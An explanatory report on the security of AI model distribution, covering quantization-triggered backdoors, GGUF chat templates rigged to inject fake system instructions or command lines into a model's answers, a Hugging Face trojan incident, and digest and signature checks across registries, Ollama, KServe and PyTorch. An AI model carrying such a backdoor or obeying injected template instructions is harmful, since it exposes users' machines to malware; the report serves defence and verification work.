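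A test can also compare only the text two models produce, which is useful when the weights are secret. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reran an existing test of this kind, which recognized 146 of 160 pairs of base and derived models and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Such tests detect that two models are related but not which came first. The paper's own method uses a third model from the same family to infer which came first, and was right in 95.3% of cases.

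These tests are good for settling who copied whom or finding the likely source of an unlabeled file, but they are much less useful for security. A file that scores 0.998 can still contain a backdoor, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that at 4 bits or fewer their tool can't reliably distinguish a quantized copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. The tool also doesn't examine the chat template.

### Models that misbehave only after quantization

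An exact match doesn't help if the problem is in the original model. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) shows how to train a model that looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once converted to a quantized GGUF file.

The attack exploits rounding. In the example above, every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 becomes code 1, so an attacker can change a weight within that range without changing the quantized copy. The attacker first trains a malicious model, then adjusts its weights until the full-precision version behaves well, keeping each weight within a range that should still round to the same value as in the malicious model. GGUF makes this harder because the scales also depend on the weights, but the researchers found that the rounding errors still leave enough room to adjust them.

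The abstract of *Mind the Gap* reports results for three language models and nine GGUF types. The largest difference was 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, followed by 85.0 for inserting content the attacker had chosen and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Liu and Tsai tried the published attack code on a small model and didn't get a working attack, but they describe that run as preliminary.

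In this attack the converter is honest, the developer's signature is valid, and anyone who repeats the conversion gets the same malicious file. Testing the full-precision model doesn't reveal the problem either, so a safety test has to use the quantized file that people will run. A developer who offers several sizes would ideally test each one.

### What else a GGUF file can contain

The attackers caught on Hugging Face in November 2026 used the chat template and the unused space at the end of the file. They did not change the weights.

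A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, a table of metadata that includes the template, a list of the blocks of weights, some padding, and the weights. According to Düzgün, llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file that the list points to. If someone appends a program after the last block, the model works as before and nobody gets a warning. The safetensors loader prevents this by rejecting any file whose listed blocks don't fill it exactly.

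Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described malicious GGUF templates in July 2025 and warned that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloaded file contained a different one. Fogel and colleagues later found that Hugging Face's automated scans missed their altered templates. The malicious part was fewer than ten lines long, and templates can run to hundreds of lines.

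### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories. The five malicious ones came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

An account called `Mir2k` had published two models with a Windows trojan after the last block of weights. The trojan could steal passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker remote control of the computer. Loading the model didn't start the trojan, but the altered template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If a user ran that command, it would extract the trojan from the model file and launch it.

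The other account, `timdedid`, had published three identical models aimed at AI agents that can run commands. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

`Mir2k` didn't activate the trap until the models had been online for several days:

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
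| --- | --- |
| 22 and 24 | `Mir2k` uploads the two models with the trojan inside and clean templates |
| 26 | `Mir2k` replaces both templates, twice; Düzgün scans the hub |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, and that an independent check counted 2,807 downloads |
| 29 | KIberblick finds a copy of a `timdedid` model still available on Ollama |

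Someone who read the templates on November 24 would have found nothing wrong. Two days later, anyone who downloaded the models from `main` got the active version. Users who had pinned the earlier commit kept the clean template, although the trojan was still in the file on their disk.

Comparing the file with a digest recorded on November 24 would have revealed the change, but a harmless correction to the template would also have changed the digest. The template and the weights share one file and one digest, so a user who wants to know whether the weights have changed has to hash each block separately, as Liu and Tsai did in their experiments.

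Digests did help find the copy on Ollama, which has its own registry of models. KIberblick requested only the manifest for `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber` and compared the SHA-256 of the model file with the one Düzgün had published. They matched, so KIberblick could identify the malicious file without downloading it. The page showed 173 downloads. When Hugging Face disabled the original, this copy was not affected.

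The number of victims is unknown. The figure in Malspark's headline, more than 2,400, is the number of downloads, and most people who downloaded a model may never have run the command.

### What the scan can't rule out

Five repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000. This suggests that the tricks the scan looked for are rare, but it doesn't measure how many GGUF models are malicious. Düzgün's published tool checks templates and hidden bytes without running the model, so it wouldn't detect a backdoor in the weights, including the kind in *Mind the Gap*. The scan also leaves out private repositories and other hubs, and a template can change after the scan. `Mir2k` had already created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as `Qwen4-27B`.

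A list of approved templates, like the lists of permitted imports for pickles, would be harder to get around than a search for suspicious instructions. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in the 1.8 million GGUF files on the hub in April, few enough for people to review. A hub could approve templates that match an official template or a known correction and flag the rest.

Users can also ignore the template in the file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends supplying a reviewed template with the option `--chat-template-file`. Düzgün's tool, `gguf-radar`, can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data and leave the weights unchanged. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool and suggested reading its code before using it. The rebuilt file has a new digest, which users need to record if they share the file with colleagues.

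Hugging Face's antivirus scan offers little protection here. KIberblick, citing the hub's documentation, reports that the scan covers only files under 2 GB, which excludes most quantized models of ordinary size.

### Conversion services

Some websites convert models for people who don't want to install conversion software. A break-in at such a service could affect every model that passes through it. In February 2024, HiddenLayer described this risk in a Hugging Face service that converted pickle files to the safer safetensors format.

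The service had to load each pickle to convert it, and HiddenLayer showed how a malicious file could take over the service and steal its bot's access token. The bot sent converted weights to repositories as pull requests, which are proposed changes that an owner can accept. An attacker with the token could have sent altered weights to any repository on the hub in the bot's name. Owners would have had good reason to accept them, since the official bot appeared to be making their model safer.

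Services that convert safetensors files to GGUF don't have to load a pickle, but their users can't tell from the converted file alone whether the service changed the weights. Users could check by repeating the conversion themselves, but then they would no longer need the service.

### How problems spread to derived models

Converting a model to GGUF removes some problems and preserves others:

| Problem in the original | What happens in the conversion |
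| --- | --- |
| Malicious code in a pickle file | It doesn't reach the GGUF file, but may run on the converter's computer |
| Malicious Python code beside the weights | It doesn't reach the GGUF file |
| An altered chat template | The conversion script normally copies it |
| A backdoor in the weights | It probably survives, though rounding can weaken it |

Fine-tuned models can inherit problems too. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged for threats such as unsafe pickle files. Other people had used 136 of them as the base for 419 further models, which had been downloaded 22,963 times in total. Protect AI had also flagged 43 of the 419.

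The most widely used flagged model, apart from test models, was `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, a small text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found 24 models derived from it. Only four had switched to safetensors. Several of those still in the older format triggered pickle warnings, and most had never been scanned. The classifier's name also appeared in the code of 449 GitHub projects. None of the recurring patterns in code that used the flagged models included a step to verify where a model came from.

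A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, and Protect AI's list includes test models from Hugging Face itself. The 43 flagged derivatives may also have problems unrelated to the base model. The count of 419 is probably too low, though, because Nguyen and colleagues traced derivatives through the label in which uploaders name the base model, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an estimate that more than 60% of models on the hub document no parent.

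It is hard to warn people after someone discovers a problem in a popular model, because a search by digest misses every quantized or fine-tuned version. To find the unlabeled ones, the hub would have to use a tool like modelDNA to compare the weights. modelDNA's public family tree covered 55 models in July 2026.

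## Container registries and Ollama

A container registry is a server that stores packaged software for other computers to download. Many companies already use one for the programs that run their models, and some now keep the models there too. Ollama has its own registry, where KIberblick found a surviving copy of a malicious model. Registry software normally compares each downloaded file with its SHA-256 digest, a check that Hugging Face's Python library doesn't do by default. But the registry usually supplies the digests along with the files, so if it replaces both a file and its digest, the user can't detect the change without a digest from somewhere else.

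### Tags, manifests and layers

Most registries follow the standards of the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry project. An OCI registry stores data as blobs, and each blob's address contains the digest of its contents. A container image, which is a program packaged with the files it needs, consists of several blobs called layers. A short text file, the manifest, lists them. The specification from OCI requires each entry to have a digest, a size and a media type, which identifies the kind of data. This entry, with the digest shortened, comes from the manifest of a large language model:

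```
"mediaType": "application/vnd.ollama.image.model"
"digest": "sha256:1ce77d0d..."
"size": 36903139456
```

The manifest has its own digest. Because the manifest contains the digests of all the layers, changing any layer changes the manifest's digest. Most people refer to a manifest by a tag, a short name such as `1.0` or `latest`, and anyone who can upload to the repository can usually move a tag to another manifest.

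A tag works much like a Git branch, and a manifest works much like a commit, except that a manifest normally doesn't identify the previous version. Users therefore can't check whether a new version descends from the one they already have.

To download ("pull") an image by its tag, the user's software fetches the manifest from the registry, then requests each layer by digest and hashes what it receives. OCI recommends returning an error if a blob doesn't match its digest. Docker, the best-known container software, hashes each layer while downloading it and fails if the hash doesn't match the digest, according to its source code on Code Climate.

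### Pulling by tag or by digest

Suppose an intruder on a registry wants to change the chat template of a model with the tag `1.0`. The new template has a different digest, so the intruder writes a new manifest and moves the tag to it. Anyone who then pulls `1.0` gets the altered template, and every file matches its digest in the new manifest.

Users can prevent this by requesting the manifest by its digest. With Docker, they put `@sha256:` and the digest after the image's name. Docker checks that the manifest's hash matches the digest in the command, then checks the layers against the manifest. The intruder can't construct another manifest with the same digest, so the pull either delivers the original files or fails. Someone who pins a Hugging Face commit has to clone the repository and hash the weights to get the same assurance.

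Docker didn't always make these comparisons properly. Day's *Properly verify manifests and layer digests on pull* describes a change that made Docker check the digest the user had typed as well as the one the registry reported. The change also fixed a more basic mistake that had left users open to attackers on the network. Docker had been comparing layers with their digests, but it treated a mismatch as an error in an experimental signing feature.

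The digest in the command should come from outside the registry. For the container images it builds for Dell's customers, Hugging Face publishes a SHA-384 digest of every image in a public dataset on its main hub, according to its *Dell Enterprise Hub supply chain security*. (SHA-384 is related to SHA-256 but produces a longer digest.) An intruder who controls only the registry can't change these digests, although a wider break-in at Hugging Face could affect both the registry and the dataset.

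The documentation calls them digests of the manifest, but its instructions are to save the image as a single archive and hash that. Different versions of Docker can write the archive differently, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean someone tampered with the image.

Hugging Face also signs these images with Cosign, Sigstore's tool for container images. Its suggested verification command accepts a signature from any automated workflow in any of the company's GitHub repositories. The command would reject an outsider's image, but a dishonest registry operator could still deliver an older signed image or one for another model. The documentation mentions model files separately from the container, so these checks may not cover the weights.

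### What happens in an Ollama pull

Ollama uses manifests and layers too. Ollama's *manifest* (2025) describes separate layers for the configuration, template, tokenizer, license and weights. A pull goes roughly as follows:

1. Ollama completes the model's name. The defaults in its source code are the registry `registry.ollama.ai`, the namespace `library` and the tag `latest`.
2. It requests the manifest for that tag.
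3. It downloads any layers that aren't already on the user's disk.
4. It compares each new layer with the digest in the manifest, and stops if they differ.
5. It saves the manifest under the model's name and tag.

User complaints are part of the evidence for the fourth step. *Ollama Downloader in Rust (ODIR)*, the page of an alternative download tool, quotes Ollama's error message, "digest mismatch, file must be downloaded again", and treats it as a known nuisance. A bad connection is a far more likely cause than an attack, but the message shows that Ollama hashes the weights and rejects them if the digest doesn't match.

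Ollama doesn't appear to support publisher signatures. The documented manifest format has no field for one, and adding a signature as an extra layer wouldn't work because Ollama ignores layers whose media types don't start with its own prefix. pkg.go.dev's *server* (2026) lists the functions that other programs can call in a May 2026 version. These include `PullModel` and `GetSHA256Digest` but nothing for checking signatures, though a list of public functions can't rule out an internal check.

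Pinning a model to a fixed version is also harder than with Docker. An older version of Ollama's code divides a model's name into protocol, registry, namespace, repository and tag, with no place for a digest. Users instead have to keep a copy of the manifest and compare its digests with those in the new one after each pull, which reveals a change only after the download.

According to Ludwig's (2026) tutorial on managing Ollama's disk space, each tag has one small manifest file, and the name of each layer's file contains its SHA-256 digest. Users can therefore check the files later by hashing them, as with Hugging Face's cache.

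This naming scheme once created a security hole. Versions of Ollama before 0.1.34 didn't check that a digest consisted of 64 hexadecimal characters, according to Mondoo's *CVE 2024 37032*. A false digest could start with `../`, which means "the folder above" in a file path, so a malicious registry could direct Ollama to a file outside its model folder.

An Ollama model can have two chat templates, one in a template layer and one inside its GGUF file. A comment in the code on pkg.go.dev indicates that Ollama can prefer the one in the GGUF file if it has more capabilities. The manifest's digests cover both templates, but a reviewer should read both because Ollama may not use the one in the template layer.

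### A correct digest for the wrong version

Ollama can also pull GGUF files from Hugging Face, which generates a manifest for Ollama to use. In August 2026, a user tried to get version 6 of a Qwen-based model this way and received version 5. The repository had "V6" in its name but contained both versions at the same precision. Hugging Face's suggested command used only the precision label, `Q8_0`, as the tag, so it didn't specify the version.

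Someone who answered in the forum thread, *Site problem for ollama pull*, requested the manifests without downloading the 36.9 GB files:

| Tag in the request | Start of the weights' digest | Version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `Q8_0` | 1ce77d0d | 5 |
| Full file name of version 5 | 1ce77d0d | 5 |
| Full file name of version 6 | 927d6b57 | 6 |

Two files matched the tag, and Hugging Face's server returned one without reporting the ambiguity. The digests were correct, and this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The user could get the right file by using its full name as the tag.

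The digests in these manifests matched the ones that Hugging Face reported for the original GGUF files, but this isn't true of every model. Ollama now prefers a format that stores each block of weights in a separate layer, and the digests of those layers won't match the digest of a single large file. The newer format does let users see which blocks changed between two versions.

### Packaging models for ordinary registries

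Other projects package models for the registries that companies already run. ModelPack, a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, specifies how to arrange weights, tokenizer and metadata in an OCI registry. The KitOps tool makes such packages, called ModelKits. Docker's Model Runner pulls models from OCI registries, including Docker Hub. *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, by the developers of the registry software Harbor, argues that companies should manage models as carefully as they manage containers.

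According to the KitOps documentation, the contents of a ModelKit "can't silently change" after upload. That is true for anyone who requests the ModelKit by digest, but someone who requests it by tag can receive a different one without warning.

Packaging can also make it harder to compare a model with the original. Container images normally store files in an archive, and the layer's digest is computed from that archive. To check the weights against IBM's pointers on Hugging Face, for example, a user must unpack the layer and hash the files inside. A signature on the package shows who vouched for it, and that may be a company's own engineer rather than the model's developer.

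### How a cluster refuses an unsigned image

Companies that run models on many machines often use Kubernetes, which starts containers in groups called pods. Before it starts a pod, Kubernetes can send the pod's specification to an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects it. Two common ones, Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller, can require signatures:

1. Someone asks Kubernetes to run a pod and names the image.
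2. The admission controller finds the image's digest and fetches the signature for it.
3. It verifies the signature with a key or identity that the company has approved, and rejects the pod if this fails.
4. If the pod passes, one of the machines pulls the image by digest and checks the layers.

If the specification had only a tag, someone could move the tag between the signature check and the download. An admission controller can prevent this by replacing the tag with the digest it verified.

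This works because the specification identifies the exact bytes. Most models reach the cluster differently. KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes, can load them from Amazon's S3 storage, Google's equivalent, Hugging Face or a plain web address. It adds a small container to the pod, called the storage initializer, which downloads the model before the model server starts. The admission controller can verify the initializer's image, but for the model it has only an address, such as `s3://models/granite`.

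An attacker who can write to that storage can replace the model after Kubernetes has admitted the pod. The initializer then downloads the replacement, and the server loads it. An admission controller could look up the address and require a particular version, but if the content at that address can change, the initializer may still download something else later. Only software that handles the download can compare the bytes with a digest.

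### Four ways to deliver a model in KServe

Georgii Kliukovkin, a software engineer who contributes to KServe, studied this problem in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. He compares four ways of delivering a model and wrote the code for two of them himself, the image volume and the registry download by the initializer:

| Delivery path | Address begins with | Who pulls the bytes | Stays on the machine for later pods | Can an admission controller verify it in advance? |
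| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Modelcar", a container that holds the model and runs beside the server | `oci://` | Container software on the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Image volume, which makes the model available to the server as a read-only folder | `oci+native://` | Kubernetes' agent on the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Registry download by the initializer | `oci+fetch://` | Storage initializer | No | No |
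| Download from object storage or a hub | `s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://` | Storage initializer | No | No |

A company could deliver the same signed model from the same registry by any of the first three routes. If the initializer downloads the model, the admission controller still can't tie its decision to the model's bytes, because the initializer fetches them after that decision. Moving a model to an OCI registry therefore doesn't automatically bring it under the cluster's signature policy.

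"Yes" in the last column also requires the address to contain a digest and the admission controller to look for it. Current tools need extra configuration to find the image in an image volume. Without that configuration, a cluster that rejects unsigned programs may accept an unsigned model.

Image volumes rely on a Kubernetes feature proposed in *KEP-4639*, which lets pods use files from a registry without including them in the main image. The feature became stable in version 1.36, and Kliukovkin's code for using it is now part of KServe. On clusters too old for image volumes, the initializer would download the files from the registry instead, but KServe's reviewers were still considering that option in July 2026.

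Tags can cause trouble here even without an attacker. According to KServe, a machine uses its local copy of a modelcar if the tag is fixed, such as `1.0`, but contacts the registry each time for `latest`. If someone moves `1.0` to a new model, machines that have the old model keep using it, while new machines download the new one. Two users of the same service could then get answers from different models. Pulling by digest instead of by tag prevents this.

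### Start-up times for models of up to 140 GB

Kliukovkin measured how long a new pod took to give its first prediction. A 140 GB download is about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. To avoid running such a model, he used a tiny real one and added random data to reach the required size. The table gives the median times for three of the four routes. He did not test the registry download by the initializer.

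| Delivery path | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image volume | First | 38.6 s | 7.4 min | 76.4 min |
| Image volume | Repeat | 11.5 s | 11.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Modelcar | First | 59.6 s | 6.1 min | 76.7 min |
| Modelcar | Repeat | 15.4 s | 15.2 s | 15.8 s |
| Object storage | First | 39.6 s | 2.3 min | 38.6 min |
| Object storage | Repeat | 30.0 s | 2.1 min | 40.7 min |

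For a 140 GB model, a repeat start took 11.7 seconds with the image volume and 40.7 minutes with object storage, about 208 times as long. The image was already on the machine, whereas the storage initializer downloads the whole model for every new pod. The first start from the registry took about twice as long as a plain download, but by the second start on the same machine, the image volume's total time was lower, at 76.6 minutes against 79.3 for object storage.

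The repeat start is fast partly because the software doesn't check the model again. Hashing 140 GB at one gigabyte per second would take 140 seconds, so it can't have happened during a start that took 11.7 seconds. The software relies on the check it made during the first pull and on the local files being unchanged since then.

The first start takes longer because the container software saves the compressed layer and then unpacks it, so it writes the model to disk twice. The test machine's disk could transfer only about 131 MB per second. The registry and the object store ran on the same machine and probably used the same disk. If so, a plain download reads 140 GB and writes 140 GB, which takes at least 36 minutes at that speed. The registry route adds another read and another write, for a total of at least 71 minutes. Both figures are close to the measured times, so the slow disk seems to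 account for most of the difference. The ratio could be quite different with faster disks.

Kliukovkin also measured the cost of verifying a 140 GB download with SHA-256:

| Method | Time | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Download only | 2,220.4 s | |
| Hash during the download | 2,219.8 s | Under 0.1% |
| Download first, then hash | 3,406.8 s | 53.4% |

Hashing during the download added no measurable time because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. But on a network that delivers data faster than one processor core can hash it, hashing would slow the download. Docker already hashes layers as they arrive. A separate pass after the download has to read the whole model from disk again, which takes about 18 minutes at 131 MB per second. For a 14 GB model, which fitted in the machine's 32 GB of memory, the separate pass added only 7%.

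Kliukovkin tested his own design, although he published the test software and raw data so that others can repeat his work. He ran all the tests on a single machine with a local network, so the results exclude delays from distant registries and from many machines downloading at once. The 11.7 seconds also don't include loading 140 GB into graphics processors, which would be necessary to run a real language model.

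The object-storage figures are less steady than the others. At 140 GB, the interquartile range of the repeat times was 35% of the median, and Kubernetes stopped the initializer for using too much memory until Kliukovkin quadrupled its limit. He didn't test KServe's optional cache for models from object storage. The factor of 208 therefore mostly shows the value of having a local copy, and a company might get much of that benefit without moving its models to a registry.

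### A proposed check inside the downloader

Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe verify models in the storage initializer, since it handles the model files. The person deploying a model could specify an expected digest, an approved signer, or both. The expected digest would be the hash of a list of all the files' digests. Before the model server starts, the initializer would hash the files, compare the result with any expected digest, and verify any signature. Signatures would use the OpenSSF format.

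The two checks respond differently to what an attacker might put in the storage:

| What the initializer receives | Expected digest | Approved signer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expected model with altered weights | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| An older release with a valid signature | Blocks it | Accepts it, unless the policy specifies the version |
| Another model from the same publisher | Blocks it | Accepts it, unless the policy specifies the model |
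| The publisher's new release | Blocks it until someone updates the digest | Accepts it, if the policy allows the version |

In strict mode, the initializer has to stop the pod if verification fails for any reason, including a missing signature, an unreachable key service or a crash in the verification software. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could get an altered model running just by deleting its signature.

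The same rule lets the attacker prevent a service from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this. For most companies, an outage is probably better than an altered model, because people notice an outage and can repair it. Someone who controls the storage could cause an outage anyway by deleting the model.

KServe also has a warning mode, which reports the problem but lets the pod start. Companies can use it to find unsigned models before they turn on enforcement, but it doesn't protect them from an attack. Each team could have its own policy, though only cluster administrators could relax it.

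The initializer checks the files only once. Another container in the same pod might be able to change them afterwards, and if only the model server restarts, it reloads the files without a new check. The proposal limits this risk by giving the server read-only access, but it assumes the other containers in the pod are trustworthy. If the initializer hashes the data as it arrives, it also won't detect disk write errors.

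Several design questions remained open in the study:

- **Old releases.** The check needs some rule about the age of a release to stop a rollback attack.
- **Hugging Face branches.** An expected digest stops matching as soon as the publisher changes `main`.
- **Encrypted models.** KServe can already decrypt models during delivery. A signature could cover either the encrypted files or the decrypted ones, and these give different assurances.
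- **Restarts.** KServe could remember that it has verified a model, but it would have to record the digest rather than the address, because the contents of the address can change.

Kliukovkin left verifying models that the initializer downloads from a registry to a later proposal, even though admission controllers can't cover those downloads. He also didn't measure the overhead of checking signatures, which doesn't depend on the model's size but may include contacting Sigstore's servers.

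The proposal was still under review in July 2026, and KServe doesn't appear to have adopted it since. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a similar Kubernetes add-on that companies can use now. The add-on inserts a container into a pod to verify the signature of a model on a storage volume, and Red Hat includes it in one of its products. However, users can't specify an expected digest, and the add-on only checks pods with a particular label, so a pod without the label can start with an unverified model.

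## Direct downloads and torrents

Some developers put a model on an ordinary web server and give people the link. A browser fetches the file without a manifest or a reference digest, so the contents go unchecked unless the developer has published a digest and the user, or the user's program, checks the file against it. A torrent link contains a digest, and torrent software checks every piece of the download against it.

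### What TLS proves about a link

TLS identifies a server by a certificate for its domain name, so how much it reveals about the publisher depends on who owns the domain.

| Where the link leads | Whose server TLS confirms | Who can replace the file | Where a reference digest may come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's site | The developer's | The site's administrators, its hosting company, and anyone who breaks into either | Usually the same site |
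| A cloud storage bucket | The cloud company's | Anyone with write access to the bucket, and the cloud company | The page or program that contains the link |
| A GitHub release | GitHub's | Anyone with write access to the repository, unless the release is immutable, and GitHub | GitHub |
| An address built into a program | Depends on the address | Whoever controls that server | The program's code |

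A bucket is a named storage area that a customer rents from a cloud company. The server at `example-lab.s3.amazonaws.com` presents Amazon's certificate, and any customer could have chosen the name `example-lab`. TLS confirms that the file came from Amazon's servers, but not which customer put it there. On Amazon's S3, all customers have traditionally shared one set of bucket names, so if a developer deletes a bucket, someone else can register the name and serve files from the old links. A developer's own domain carries a similar risk, because if the registration lapses, the next owner can get a valid certificate for it.

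Users often don't see the download links built into programs. For example, OpenWhispr, a transcription program, depends on two other companies for its models. Company networks often block `huggingface.co` and GitHub, so its help pages explain that the models come from those sites "rather than from us".

### A wrong digest that nobody reported

Before Hugging Face became the usual place to share models, researchers shared many image-recognition models through the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki that listed 39 of them in 2017. A typical entry linked to a short GitHub page with a download link and a SHA-1 digest. The weights were usually on another server because they were too large for GitHub.

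In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier with a backdoor that made it mistake stop signs with a certain sticker for speed-limit signs. They also examined how an attacker could get such a model into the Caffe Model Zoo. The attacker could edit the wiki so that an entry linked to a different GitHub page, which listed a correct digest for the altered model. Or the attacker could replace the weights on the external server, or during the download if the server used plain HTTP. The weights would then no longer match the digest on the original GitHub page, but users would notice only if they checked.

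One model in the zoo, Network in Network, already had a SHA-1 that didn't match its file. Its page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues also found 22 pages that gave no digest.

The cause was probably harmless. The author had changed the digest once, and neither the old value nor the new one matched the current file, so Gu and colleagues suspect that the author later updated the weights and forgot the digest. Caffe's own download script checked the SHA-1, so anyone who used it should have seen an error. Most people had presumably downloaded the model by hand, or had seen the error and worked around it. One neglected page is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that users are unlikely to detect tampering. Still, an attacker who had replaced those weights would have produced the same mismatch, and apparently nobody would have reported it.

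### PyTorch's file-name digests

PyTorch, a library most AI researchers use to build and run neural networks, has a convention for including part of a file's digest in its download link. The function `load_state_dict_from_url` downloads weights from any web address, and the filename can include the first eight or more hexadecimal digits of the file's SHA-256, as in `resnet18-5c106cde.pth`, a small image classifier.

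Putting digits of the digest in the file name is better than posting the digest beside the download, because the link is usually in a program the user already has. An intruder on the storage server can replace the file but can't change the name the program requests, including those digits.

By default, however, the function ignores those digits, because the option `check_hash` is set to `False` in PyTorch's source code from April 2025. An example in PyTorch's documentation downloads `resnet18-5c106cde.pth` without turning the option on. An older version of the function, described in Caffe2's documentation, had no such option and always compared the digits. The developers presumably made the check optional so that people could load files without those digits in their names. PaddlePaddle's `load_state_dict_from_url`, the equivalent function in a Chinese library, has the same convention and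 default.

If the user sets `check_hash=True`, the function works as follows:

1. It looks in the file's name for hexadecimal digits between a hyphen and a period.
2. It computes the file's SHA-256 during the download.
3. It compares as many leading digits of the result as the name contains.
4. If they differ, it deletes the file and reports an error.

The minimum of eight digits is a convention that the function doesn't enforce. If the name contains only four, the function compares those four. If the name contains none, the function skips the comparison the user asked for and gives no warning.

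The function also doesn't check files already in its cache, which it looks up by name alone. If two programs request different files called `model.pth` from different sites and both use the default folder, the second program gets the first program's file. Including digits from the digest in the filename makes such mix-ups very unlikely, which is the other reason for the convention.

An attacker who replaces one of these files may be able to run commands on the computer that loads it, as well as change the model's answers. Many `.pth` files contain pickles, and in the April 2025 code this function lets a pickle run commands by default. PyTorch's general loading function had already switched to a safer default, but this function overrides it.

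### How much eight digits prove

Eight hexadecimal digits are 32 bits, which is plenty for detecting accidental damage because a random file has a one in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) chance of matching them.

An attacker can prepare a malicious file, then repeatedly change a few unimportant bytes until the digest begins with the right eight digits, which takes 4.3 billion trials on average. The size of the file hardly matters, because SHA-256 processes a file from start to finish. If the changes are near the end, the attacker can save the intermediate result and recompute only the last part. A fast graphics card can run roughly 10 billion such trials a second.

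| Digits compared | Bits | Expected trials | Time at 10 billion trials a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 0.4 seconds |
| 16 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 58 years |
| 64 (the full SHA-256) | 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁵⁹ years |

Checking 16 digits of a file's hash would stop most attackers, but someone with a thousand graphics cards could produce a file that matches them in about three weeks. Nobody can match all 64 digits by trial and error.

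A dishonest publisher has an easier task because they can vary both files. Producing a harmless file and a malicious file whose digests share the first eight digits takes only about 100,000 trials. The publisher could show reviewers the harmless file and later replace it with the malicious one at the same address. Producing two files that share the full digest would take around 2¹²⁸ trials, which is also out of reach.

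### Full digests in program code

OpenAI's speech-recognition program, Whisper, has each model's full digest in its code, as a 64-digit hexadecimal folder name in the model's download link. In a copy of the code on the Chinese site OpenI, the download function uses this folder name as the expected SHA-256. The models are stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. An intruder there could replace a model, but Whisper would reject the new file unless the intruder had also changed the copy of Whisper on the user's computer.

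Whisper makes this comparison automatically. In an error log from an application on Hugging Face, the progress bar for the `large-v2` model stopped at 2.86 of 2.87 GB, and Whisper rejected the file because its SHA-256 did not match. The connection had probably dropped just before the end. Whisper also hashes a cached model each time it loads it. If the cached file is damaged, Whisper downloads it again automatically, but after a failed new download, as in this log, the user has to retry. Mintlify's *load model* describes the automatic download without making this distinction.

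The digest also ties each model to a version of the program. In the OpenI copy, the names `large` and `large-v2` point to the same file. OpenAI later pointed `large` to a newer model, so the same name can give a user a different model, but only after they update Whisper.

Opus, a widely used audio format, has a script that downloads neural-network data from its developers' site. The script, Valin's *download_model.sh*, compares the data's SHA-256 hash with a value passed to it and stops if the two differ. But if the computer has no `sha256sum` program, the script skips the comparison and prompts the user to check by hand, which few people will do during an installation.

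Writing digests into the code is awkward for an application that offers hundreds of models, since each new model would require a new version of the program. LocalAI, which runs models on the user's own computer, instead keeps a catalog in a text file in its GitHub repository. Catalog entries give a download link, often to Hugging Face, and the file's SHA-256, so LocalAI would detect if someone replaced the file on Hugging Face. But LocalAI normally fetches the latest catalog, so anyone who can edit the catalog can change a link and its digest together. If an entry has no digest, LocalAI downloads the file without checking it.

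A catalog stored in the same place as the models gives less protection. Hugging Face's *whisperkit coreml*, a repository page for versions of Whisper packaged for one application, lists the size and SHA-256 of every package. Each package also contains digests for its individual files. The application would need its own copy of the list to detect a takeover of the account.

### GitHub releases

On GitHub, developers can attach files to a release, which is a version of their project marked with a Git tag. PyTorch's documentation recommends this for weights under 2 GB. According to GitHub's *About releases*, a release can have up to 1,000 files, each smaller than 2 GiB. The 17.58 GB of weights in IBM's Granite would fit if split into at least nine files.

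GitHub now computes a SHA-256 digest for each file when the developer uploads it, and displays the digest beside the file (GitHub, *Releases now expose digests for release assets*, 2025). Files from before June 2025 generally don't have one, so the developers of uv, a tool for installing Python software, had to keep using their own lists of digests for older releases (uv, *Use SHA256 from GitHub API for Python downloads*).

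Despite these digests, a publisher, or an intruder using the publisher's account, can change an ordinary release by deleting a file and uploading another under the same name. The link stays the same, and GitHub displays the new file's digest.

Publishers can prevent this with a setting that GitHub made generally available in October 2025. According to GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025), once a publisher turns it on for a repository or an organization, nobody can add, change or delete files in new releases, or move their tags. These releases stay locked even if the publisher later turns the setting off. Releases from before the setting was turned on can still be changed unless the publisher republishes them.

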